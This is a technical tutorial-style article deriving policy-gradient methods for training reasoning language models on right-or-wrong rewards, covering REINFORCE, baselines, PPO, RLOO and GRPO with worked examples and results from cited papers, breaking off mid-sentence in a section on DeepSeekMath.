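# Policy-Gradient Methods for Training Language Models on Right-or-Wrong Rewards, and Why Group-Relative Baselines Became the Default

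## How a model learns from a right-or-wrong mark

Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a system by trial and reward. The system acts partly at random, something scores the result, and the algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring actions more probable. Developers use these methods to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. The model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, a program marks the attempt right or wrong, and the training step makes the right attempts more likely. The methods in use share that outline but differ in what they compare a reward with, how they scale the comparison, how far they let the model move in one update, and whether they keep it close to its starting point. Developers now usually compare an answer's reward with the rewards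 of other answers to the same prompt. This comparison became the default through GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

### One mark for a whole answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and draws one. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the complete answer with its reasoning, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The probability of an answer is then a product over its tokens:

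$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $y_t$. The distribution $\pi_\theta$ over answers is the policy. For reasoning models, $T$ is large. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes problems that take 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer.

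Once the answer is complete, a checker sets $r(x,y) = 1$ if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic algebra software and proof assistants as checkers for mathematics, and unit tests for code. The usual name for training on such marks, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of an open family of models. The Tulu developers kept the existing machinery for training on human preferences but replaced the neural network that predicted those preferences with a checking function.

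A checker can pass an incorrect program if the tests are weak, and it can reject a correct answer if it fails to parse the format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls false passes the only failure mode of the approach, which leaves out these false rejections.

Researchers call a reward of this kind sparse. The model makes thousands of choices and gets back at most one bit of information about them, with no hint of which choices mattered. A sound derivation with a slip in the last line gets 0, and a lucky guess after pages of nonsense gets 1. The software attaches the reward to the last token and gives every earlier token zero. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) call this the "Zero-Reward Assumption" in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They find it implausible, because a reader grasps most of a response well before the final word, but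 they also prove that it does less harm than it might seem to. Even if each token had some true reward, a single score for the whole response would still give a correct estimate of the learning direction on average, provided that the score is the (possibly discounted) sum of the token rewards. Individual estimates can still be far from that average, and this noise is the problem with sparse rewards.

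### From expected reward to REINFORCE

The quantity to maximise, for one prompt, is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is the success rate $p$, the probability that the current policy answers the prompt correctly. Training averages this over many prompts, but the derivation needs only one.

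To improve $J$, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which $J$ rises fastest. The mark for a fixed answer does not depend on $\theta$, so the derivative falls on the probabilities alone:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible text. Nor can anyone estimate it yet by sampling answers from the model, because the sum no longer weights each answer by its probability. A small identity puts the weights back. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

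$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

This is the policy gradient. It is an average over answers the model writes, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling a few answers, marking them, and averaging the results. The checker can be any program, since the formula doesn't use its derivative.

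Because the log of a product is a sum, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ splits into one term per token. Each term points in the direction that makes its token more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. The same reward multiplies every term, so a right answer reinforces all its tokens with equal weight, including false starts and filler.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into the algorithm he named REINFORCE. After each answer the parameters change by

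$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a baseline, which for the moment can be zero. Williams also covered the case that matters here, in which a system takes many steps and receives one reward at the end. He proved that the average update, with a constant learning rate, points exactly along the gradient of expected reward. That is what it means for the estimate to be unbiased: each sample may point almost anywhere, but the samples have the right mean.

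Individual gradient estimates can vary widely around the true gradient. Suppose the model solves a prompt once in a hundred tries. With $b = 0$, the ninety-nine wrong answers contribute nothing, and the correct one raises the probability of all its tokens, relevant or not. A different correct answer would have raised the probability of a different set. The effects on choices that have no bearing on correctness cancel out, but only over a great many answers. Lambert also notes, of sparse rewards in general, that returns of only 0 or 1 vary more than returns that cluster closely. Williams had already found the many-step version "especially slow" and attributed this to spreading credit and blame evenly over everything the system had done.

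### Subtracting a baseline

When a model solves a prompt nine times in ten, a right answer provides little new information. Without a baseline, each right answer still produces a full-strength update, and the rare wrong answer produces none. It would be better to compare each reward $r$ with a baseline $b$, the model's average reward on that prompt. The difference $A = r - b$ is the advantage, and its sign determines whether the update makes an answer more or less likely.

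Subtracting $b$ looks as if it should change the gradient. On average it does not, as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] &= b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \\
&= b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
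\end{aligned}
$$

The extra term vanishes because probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. We can take $b$ out of the sum in the first line only because it is the same for every $y$. A baseline may therefore depend on the prompt and, in a token-by-token version, on the text before the token, but not on the answer being judged.

The natural choice of baseline is the success rate $p$. Although $p$ is an average over answers, it is fixed for a given prompt and policy, so the proof covers it. A right answer then has advantage $1 - p$ and a wrong one $-p$. On the prompt that the model solves nine times in ten, a right answer has advantage $+0.1$ and a wrong one $-0.9$. On a prompt that it solves one time in ten, the advantages are $+0.9$ and $-0.1$, so in both cases the less likely result changes the model more.

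The baseline removes more noise on prompts the model usually gets right. Let $S$ be the average squared length of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and assume that it is about the same for right and wrong answers. The average squared length of a one-answer gradient estimate is then $pS$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)S$ with $b = p$. The baseline therefore reduces it by a fraction $p$, which is 90% on a prompt the model gets right 90% of the time but only 10% on one it gets right 10% of the time. Hard prompts are difficult to learn from because right answers are rare, and no baseline makes them more common.

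Strictly, $p$ is not the best possible baseline. The value that minimises the variance weights each reward by the squared length of its gradient term:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\big]},$$

which equals $p$ only when that length has nothing to do with being right. Williams knew that the mean reward was not the exact optimum. He noted that the true optimum is harder to estimate, and that simulations by Peter Dayan had found only a slight gain from using it. Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 6*, of a Stanford course, still teaches the expected return as the near-optimal choice.

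A good baseline can also change where training ends up. Williams describes a single unit that chooses between two outputs, both of which receive a positive reward. With $b = 0$, whichever output is sampled gets reinforced, so the unit follows a biased random walk that can settle permanently on the worse output. If $b$ lies between the two rewards, every update favors the better output. The expected gradient is the same in both cases, but training uses sampled gradients, which depend on $b$.

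Some papers, such as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), score answers $+1$ and $-1$ instead of 1 and 0. By the same algebra, this is equivalent to using the 0/1 reward with a fixed baseline of one half and twice the step size, since $2r - 1 = 2(r - \tfrac{1}{2})$.

The value of $p$ is unknown. It differs from prompt to prompt and changes as the model learns, so a method has to estimate it. One way is to average the marks of several answers to the same prompt. The older way, which came with the algorithm that language-model developers already had, is to train a second network to predict $p$.

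### PPO, the inherited method

That algorithm is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied it to GPT-3. In both language-model projects, people compared outputs, a reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer, and PPO trained the policy to score well with the reward model. *Tulu 3* later used PPO with checkers that mark answers right or wrong.

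PPO's second network, the critic, takes the prompt and a partial answer and predicts the reward to come. With a 0/1 reward and no other terms, the ideal prediction is the probability that the policy will finish correctly from that point, which is $p$ before the first token. A critic can thus supply a new baseline at every token. If the prediction drops sharply after some step, that step was probably a mistake, and its tokens can be given a more negative advantage than the rest. Computing the per-token advantages $A_t$ from these predictions involves further settings, which matter a good deal when answers are long.

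PPO also allows several updates from one batch of answers. This is attractive when generating the answers is the slow part, but after the first update the answers no longer come from the current model. They come from the old policy, the version that wrote them. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio, the probability of a token now divided by its probability then:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

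Maximising $\rho_t A_t$ with no restraint invites trouble, because the optimiser can keep raising the ratio of any token with a positive advantage on the strength of one stale sample. So PPO maximises a clipped version:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function leaves $\rho_t$ unchanged if it is between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that range. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The effect on a token depends on the sign of its advantage and on where its ratio falls relative to that range.

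| Advantage | Ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ | Ratio inside the range | Ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | push up | push up | no push |
| Negative | no push | push down | push down |

If a token had probability 0.10 when the old policy wrote it, the incentive to raise that probability ends at 0.12 when its advantage is positive, and the incentive to lower it ends at 0.08 when its advantage is negative. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient when the probability has moved past one of these limits in the wrong direction. For example, an earlier update might have lowered the probability of a token with positive advantage to 0.07, a ratio of 0.7. The unclipped term is then smaller than the clipped one, so its gradient remains and the next update can raise the probability again.

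Once a token's ratio reaches the limit, clipping removes the objective's incentive to move it further, but gradients from other tokens can still push it past the limit because all tokens share the same parameters. Clipping also has no effect on the first update of a batch, when every ratio is exactly 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with the critic's advantages. Lambert describes one to four updates per batch as common practice, so clipping has little effect in some training runs.

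The original evidence for clipping is strong, but it comes from a setting very different from language-model training. Schulman and colleagues ran each variant on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82, against 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. Without clipping or any other restraint, the score was $-0.39$, worse than acting at random. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. These results show that some restraint matters when a method reuses its data heavily, but they are weak evidence for any particular value of $\varepsilon$ in a model with billions of parameters.

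### The KL penalty

A second restraint, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the start of training. The KL divergence between the two is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty lowers the reward in proportion to this divergence, with a coefficient $\beta$. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the reward becomes $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. They wanted it to keep the text varied and coherent, and to keep the policy from producing text for which the reward model's scores were meaningless. Typical values of $\beta$ are small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward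 models, which are harder to exploit. Clipping cannot replace the penalty because it measures change from the old policy, which is updated with every batch, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. Programs have to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and there is more than one way to do it.

### Four models, and the one a checker replaces

PPO on human preferences therefore uses at least four models, as *Efficient RLHF* (2023) explains. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the memory each one needs if it has $N$ parameters. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the optimiser has to store gradients and running averages alongside the weights.

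| Model | Job | Trained or frozen | Memory in bytes | Needed with a checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes the answers | trained | $18N$ | yes |
| Critic | predicts the reward from a partial answer | trained | $18N$ | only for a learned baseline |
| Reward model | scores the finished answer | frozen | $2N$ | no |
| Reference model | anchors the KL penalty | frozen | $2N$ | only for a KL penalty |

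The total is $40N$ bytes, about 280 gigabytes for a model of seven billion parameters. Using a checker removes the reward model and the errors of a learned reward, but saves only a twentieth of the memory. The critic takes up nearly half, and a checker does not replace it, so removing it requires another source for the baseline. Removing both models reduces the total to $20N$ bytes, or about 140 gigabytes, with the reference model still loaded, though sampling several answers per prompt adds to the work of generation.

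The checker does indirectly weaken the case for a critic. Both *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to score text. With a checker there is no reward model to copy, unless someone trains one for the purpose. The critic then has to learn to predict, partway through a very long answer, whether the answer will be marked right, and it has to learn this from the same sparse marks as the policy.

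### A running example

Take one prompt, a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. The policy writes eight answers to it. The checker compares the final number in each with the known solution and finds that answers 1 and 2 match and the other six do not. The rewards are

$$r = (1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0).$$

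## Leave-one-out REINFORCE and the group mean as a baseline

Two of the eight answers in the example are right, which suggests a success rate $p$ of about a quarter. Sampling several answers to a prompt gives an estimate of $p$ without a critic. ReMax and RLOO, the two simplest critic-free methods for language models, both use extra answers this way, but they use different ones.

### A baseline from one greedy answer

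Li and colleagues proposed ReMax in 2023. The model writes two answers to each prompt. It samples one in the usual way and writes the other greedily, taking the most probable token at every position. The greedy answer's reward is the baseline:

$$A = r(x, y) - r(x, y^{\text{greedy}}).$$

The greedy answer depends only on the prompt and the current parameters, so subtracting its reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Li and colleagues justified dropping the critic by pointing to the sparse reward. Every reward before the last token is zero, so they describe such tasks as "close to single-stage optimization problems" (quoted by He and colleagues).

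With a checker, this baseline is always 0 or 1, while $p$ is usually in between. If the greedy answer is right, a sampled right answer has advantage 0 and a wrong one $-1$. If the greedy answer is wrong, the advantages are $+1$ and 0. We again assume that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ has average squared length $S$ for both right and wrong answers. The average squared length of the gradient estimate is then $(1-p)S$ when the greedy answer is right and $pS$ when it is wrong, compared with $p(1-p)S$ for the baseline $b = p$. On a prompt with $p = 0.9$ and a right greedy answer, that is $0.10S$ against $0.09S$, so ReMax loses very little. At $p = 0.5$ it is $0.50S$ against $0.25S$, so the estimate is twice as noisy as with $b = p$. ReMax also spends compute generating the greedy answer, which it doesn't train on.

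### A baseline from the other answers

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) trains on every answer it generates. The usual citation is *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019), a workshop paper about the travelling salesman problem. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) also credits Salimans and Knowles (2014) with the estimator. Kool and his co-authors trained a network to find short tours through 20 points. They sampled several tours for each set of points and judged each tour against the others. They compared this method with alternatives, including a single sampled tour with a greedy tour as its baseline, which is the same idea as in ReMax. They concluded that sampling several tours achieved the same performance with less data.

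For $G$ answers to one prompt, the baseline for answer $i$ is the average reward of the other $G-1$:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j, \qquad A_i = r_i - b_i.$$

This baseline is random, but the model samples its answers independently, so $b_i$ is independent of $y_i$. If $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, then $\mathbb{E}[b_i s_i] = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i] = p \cdot 0 = 0$, so the gradient estimate is unbiased for any group of two or more answers.

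In the running example, the seven answers other than answer 1 include one right answer. The baseline for answer 1 is $1/7$ and its advantage is $6/7 \approx 0.857$. The seven answers other than answer 3 include two right ones, so answer 3 has baseline $2/7$ and advantage $-0.286$. The full set is

$$A = (0.857,\ 0.857,\ -0.286,\ -0.286,\ -0.286,\ -0.286,\ -0.286,\ -0.286),$$

which sums to zero.

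### The argument against PPO's machinery

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) brought RLOO to language models in *Back to Basics*. They argued that fine-tuning has little need for PPO's safeguards against destructive updates. Those safeguards suit networks that start from random parameters, where one noisy update can ruin the policy. A pretrained language model starts out competent and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, so they expected destructive updates to be rare.

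They tested this by changing parts of PPO. PPO's $\lambda$ setting controls how much the advantages rely on the critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic supplies only a baseline. At lower values, its predictions partly replace the final reward, which reduces noise but adds the critic's errors. The reward the model reached fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and switching it off slightly improved the results. They also proposed treating the whole answer as one action, since the reward model scores only whole answers.

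The rewards in these experiments came from human preferences, not from a checker. Ahmadian and colleagues trained two models of about seven billion parameters, Pythia and Llama, to summarise posts (the TL;DR dataset) or to act as a helpful and harmless assistant (HH). GPT-4 compared each model's output with a reference text, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

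| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO with $\lambda = 1$, no clipping and no importance ratio | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO in the last column probably overstates the difference. The PPO model's replies on that task averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run failed. The ten-point gap on TL;DR is better evidence. Plain REINFORCE, which doesn't use a group, also beat PPO in all three settings.

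The claim about pretrained models doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it could well hold when a checker supplies the reward. The case against critics is harder to transfer, because a 60-token answer has few points at which a critic could distinguish a good step from a bad one, and reasoning models write answers hundreds of times as long.

### Keeping the answer in its own baseline

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the answer's own reward. That breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the answer it judges, but the damage is only a constant factor. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a two-line proof. The rewards in the group add up to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, so the group mean is

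$$\bar r = \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G},$$

and therefore

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G\,r_i - r_i - (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

In the example, the group mean is 0.25. The advantages are 0.75 and $-0.25$, which are seven eighths of the leave-one-out values, so the expected gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to seven eighths of its length.

A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this constant factor. Adam, the optimiser in most training runs, largely removes it by dividing each gradient by a running measure of its size. The factor can still matter if the loss contains a separate KL term, because at $G = 8$ the group mean gives that term about 14% more weight relative to the reward. Otherwise, RLOO and a plain group mean are the same method. GRPO in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts.

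The leave-one-out gradient has another form, which makes it easier to see what the group contributes. Substituting the definition of $b_i$ and collecting terms in pairs gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} s_i\,(r_i - b_i) = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j).$$

The update is an average over all pairs of answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, a pair contributes only if one answer is right and the other is wrong, in which case it moves the model toward the right answer and away from the wrong one. In the example, $2 \times 6 = 12$ of the 28 pairs contribute.

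### How many answers per prompt

Extra answers cost generation time, usually the most expensive part of training. If the number of answers per update is fixed, larger groups also mean fewer prompts. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, noticed that the average over pairs is a U-statistic, a kind of estimator that statisticians have studied since the 1940s, and used the existing theory to break down its error. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, then made the result exact. For $B$ prompts with $G$ answers each, the expected squared distance between the estimated gradient and the true one is

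$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

Let $g_x$ be the true gradient for prompt $x$ and $g$ its average over prompts. The first constant, $c_1 = \mathbb{E}\lVert g_x - g\rVert^2$, measures how much the true gradient varies across prompts. Sampling more answers to the same prompt does not reduce this part of the error.

The second, $c_2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert (r-p)s - g_x\rVert^2$, is the noise of individual answers that would remain if the trainer knew $p$ exactly.

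The third is the price of not knowing $p$:

$$c_3 = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2\,\big] + \mathbb{E}\lVert g_x\rVert^2.$$

An estimate of $p$ from $G-1$ other answers has variance $p(1-p)/(G-1)$, and this is where the additional $G-1$ in the third term comes from.

Now fix the total number of answers at $N = BG$. Replacing $B$ by $N/G$ turns the error into

$$\frac{1}{N}\left( c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1} \right).$$

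The first term grows with $G$ and the last one shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $c_1 = c_3/(G-1)^2$, so the best group size is

$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

It does not depend on $N$. A trainer with more hardware should add prompts and leave the groups as they are.

Gong and colleagues measured the constants on three synthetic tasks and two sets of mathematics problems, 150 steps into training. They used models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and only the gradients of the last four layers to save computation. The group sizes in the table follow from the ratios of these constants.

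| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | $G^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Converting number bases | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28.2 | 6.3 |
| Prime factorisation | 40.9 | 7.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 290.9 | 18.1 |
| DAPO-Math-17k (harder problems) | 507.3 | 23.5 |

On all five tasks, $c_2$ and $c_3$ were nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the last two terms of the error add up to $c_2/(B(G-1))$, which is the noise of a group of $G-1$ answers with a perfect baseline. Estimating the baseline from the group therefore adds about as much noise as losing one answer per prompt, which is half of a group of two but an eighth of a group of eight. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared gradient estimates on 500 arithmetic questions. At $G = 8$ the group baseline was close to one that used the true success rate, and at 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable.

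The optimum is also very flat. With the constants for DAPO-Math-17k, groups of 8 have 6% more error than the best size, and groups of 64 have 4% more. Only small groups do much worse, with 21% more error at $G = 4$ and 78% more at $G = 2$. The choice between 8 and 64 should therefore make little difference to the trained model.

Experiments mostly support this. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 answers per update and groups of 4 to 128, repeating each run five times. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint but the first, but most differences were not statistically significant. On the harder MATH dataset, they used a 7-billion-parameter model and could do only one run per setting. Groups of 64 or 128 did best, and with 4,096 answers per update the best and worst group sizes scored less than one percentage point apart.

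The best group size changes during training, so Gong and colleagues built a method that adjusts it. At the start, at steps 25 and 50, and every 50 steps after that, the trainer generates a separate batch of answers, estimates $c_1$ and $c_3$ from it, and resets $G$. Because $c_1$ is so small, its estimate can come out near zero or even negative, and the formula then gives an enormous $G$. Gong and colleagues therefore add a margin for uncertainty that penalises large groups when the estimate of $c_1$ is poor. The extra sampling and calculation lengthened training by 7 to 10%.

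They compared the adaptive method with fixed sizes from 2 to 64. It generally had the highest test accuracy on GSM8K and the synthetic tasks, averaged over five runs. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the DAPO problems and tested it on ten mathematics benchmarks.

| Group size | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40.81 |
| 8 | 43.68 |
| 16 | 44.20 |
| 32 | 41.39 |
| 64 | 44.47 |
| Adaptive | 45.14 |

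The result for groups of 32 is about three points below those for groups of 16 and 64. The error formula has a single minimum, so it cannot produce this dip, which is most likely due to variation between runs. If chance can move the average by three points, the adaptive method's lead of 0.67 points over groups of 64 is weak evidence that it works better. The five-run results on smaller models are better support for adaptive sizing, but even there a fixed size of 16 or more seems reasonable. The theory also leaves out Adam, division by the standard deviation and repeated updates on one batch, all of which are common in practice.

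### Groups of two

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with two answers per prompt kept 98.1% of the performance it had with sixteen, using 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time. The reasoning above would predict a larger loss from such small groups. Since 12.5% is the ratio of two to sixteen, both versions were trained on the same number of prompts.

They explain this by arguing that GRPO works by contrast, as DPO does, raising the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones, rather than by having an accurate baseline. Two answers from one model to the same prompt tend to be similar, so their gradients are correlated, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the noise. If the correlation is $\rho$, subtracting with the optimal weight removes a fraction $\rho^2$ of the variance. A bigger group only averages over more of these contrasts.

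This is less radical than it sounds, because the pairwise formula shows that subtracting a leave-one-out baseline is the same arithmetic as contrasting right answers with wrong ones. Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that GRPO beats methods with more accurate baselines, and they count RLOO among these. But RLOO's baseline can't be more accurate than GRPO's, since subtracting either one gives the same result up to a constant factor.

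Their explanation of why pairs give the right update on average is more convincing. In a pair, a right answer has advantage $+1$ if its partner is wrong and 0 if its partner is also right. The partner is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the average advantage is $1-p$, the same as with the true baseline $p$. A wrong answer has advantage $-1$ if its partner is right and 0 otherwise, so its average advantage is $-p$, which also matches. Each pair gives a crude estimate, but training averages over thousands of them.

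For a mixed pair, dividing by the standard deviation turns the group-mean advantages of $\pm\tfrac12$ into $\pm1$, which are the leave-one-out values. GRPO with groups of two is therefore the same as RLOO with two answers. Ahmadian and colleagues had already found little difference between two answers and four on preference rewards, with average win rates of 61.3% and 61.9%. The comparison between groups of two and sixteen changed both the group size and the weighting of prompts, because dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy prompts extra weight with sixteen answers but not with two. The experiment doesn't show how much of the result is due to each change.

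*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends pairs for success rates between 30 and 70%, and warns that below 10% both answers in a pair are often wrong. A pair contains one right and one wrong answer with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 9.5% at $p = 0.05$. At the same success rate, a group of sixteen contains both kinds 56% of the time. If each prompt comes up only a few times, most hard prompts will never produce a mixed pair. This matters less if the trainer uses the saved answers on more prompts. Sixteen answers at $p = 0.05$ include 0.8 right ones on average, however the trainer groups them, and in pairs 95% of the right answers are matched with a wrong one. The remaining disadvantage of pairs is the additional noise that the error formula predicts. Near-equal benchmark scores suggest that training can tolerate much of this noise, at least on prompts of moderate difficulty.

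### The bias in mixed groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) seems to contradict the proof that leave-one-out is unbiased. It studies the advantage $r_i - \bar r$ only in mixed groups, since groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute nothing to the update. It proves that in mixed groups the mean $\bar r$ is too high on average when $p < \tfrac12$ and too low when $p > \tfrac12$, so right answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too little blame.

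The average of $\bar r$ over mixed groups follows from taking out the groups with no right answers and those with nothing else:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, the expected mean of a mixed group is 0.176, well above the true success rate. A mixed group of eight has at least one right answer, so its mean can't be lower than 0.125.

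Yang and colleagues also state that the bias disappears when silent groups are included, and looking at right and wrong answers separately shows why. With $p = 0.1$, a right answer should have an advantage of 0.9. In mixed groups of eight, its average advantage is 0.90 with leave-one-out and 0.79 with the full group mean, which is lower only by the usual factor of seven eighths.

The selection affects the wrong answers. Their advantage should be $-0.1$, but in mixed groups the leave-one-out value averages $-0.192$. Only 52% of wrong answers land in mixed groups, and the rest have advantage zero, so the average over all groups is still correct, since $0.52 \times (-0.192) \approx -0.1$.

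Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong add nothing to the sum, so replacing them with groups from fresh prompts makes the expected gradient longer but doesn't change its direction. This argument applies only to plain subtraction of the mean. When GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, small groups give hard prompts too little weight. Bay and Yearick calculate, for a simplified model with one parameter per prompt, that groups of eight deliver 93% of the large-group update at a success rate of $p = 0.5$ but only 54% at $p = 0.05$.

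Yang and colleagues correct the advantages with a weight based on how a prompt's group mean compares with a running average of the model's accuracy. Right answers count for more on harder-than-average prompts, and wrong answers count for more on easier ones. Adding this weight to GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an eight-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's gains on the MATH500 benchmark came mainly from the hardest problems. These results are consistent with the weight correcting a bias, but putting more emphasis on rare successes could also produce them.

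## DeepSeekMath and the first form of GRPO

The group mean came into wide use through *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly about data. It appeared in February 2024, the same month that Ahmadian and colleagues argued for RLOO. Shao, Wang and colleagues collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on it, fine-tuned the model on 776,000 worked examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. For this last stage they introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which they presented as a variant of PPO that needs less memory.

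### Three reasons for dropping the critic

The first reason for removing the critic was the memory and compute needed to store and train it. Without it, the memory for a seven-billion-parameter model falls from PPO's 280 gigabytes to 154, with the reward and reference models still loaded.

The second reason was that a critic has to predict the reward at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the last one. Shao and colleagues wrote that this "may complicate" training an accurate critic. They did not test the claim, since none of their experiments included PPO.

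A third reason takes up one sentence in the paper, and later accounts often leave it out. Reward models usually learn from human comparisons of two answers to the same prompt, with the loss

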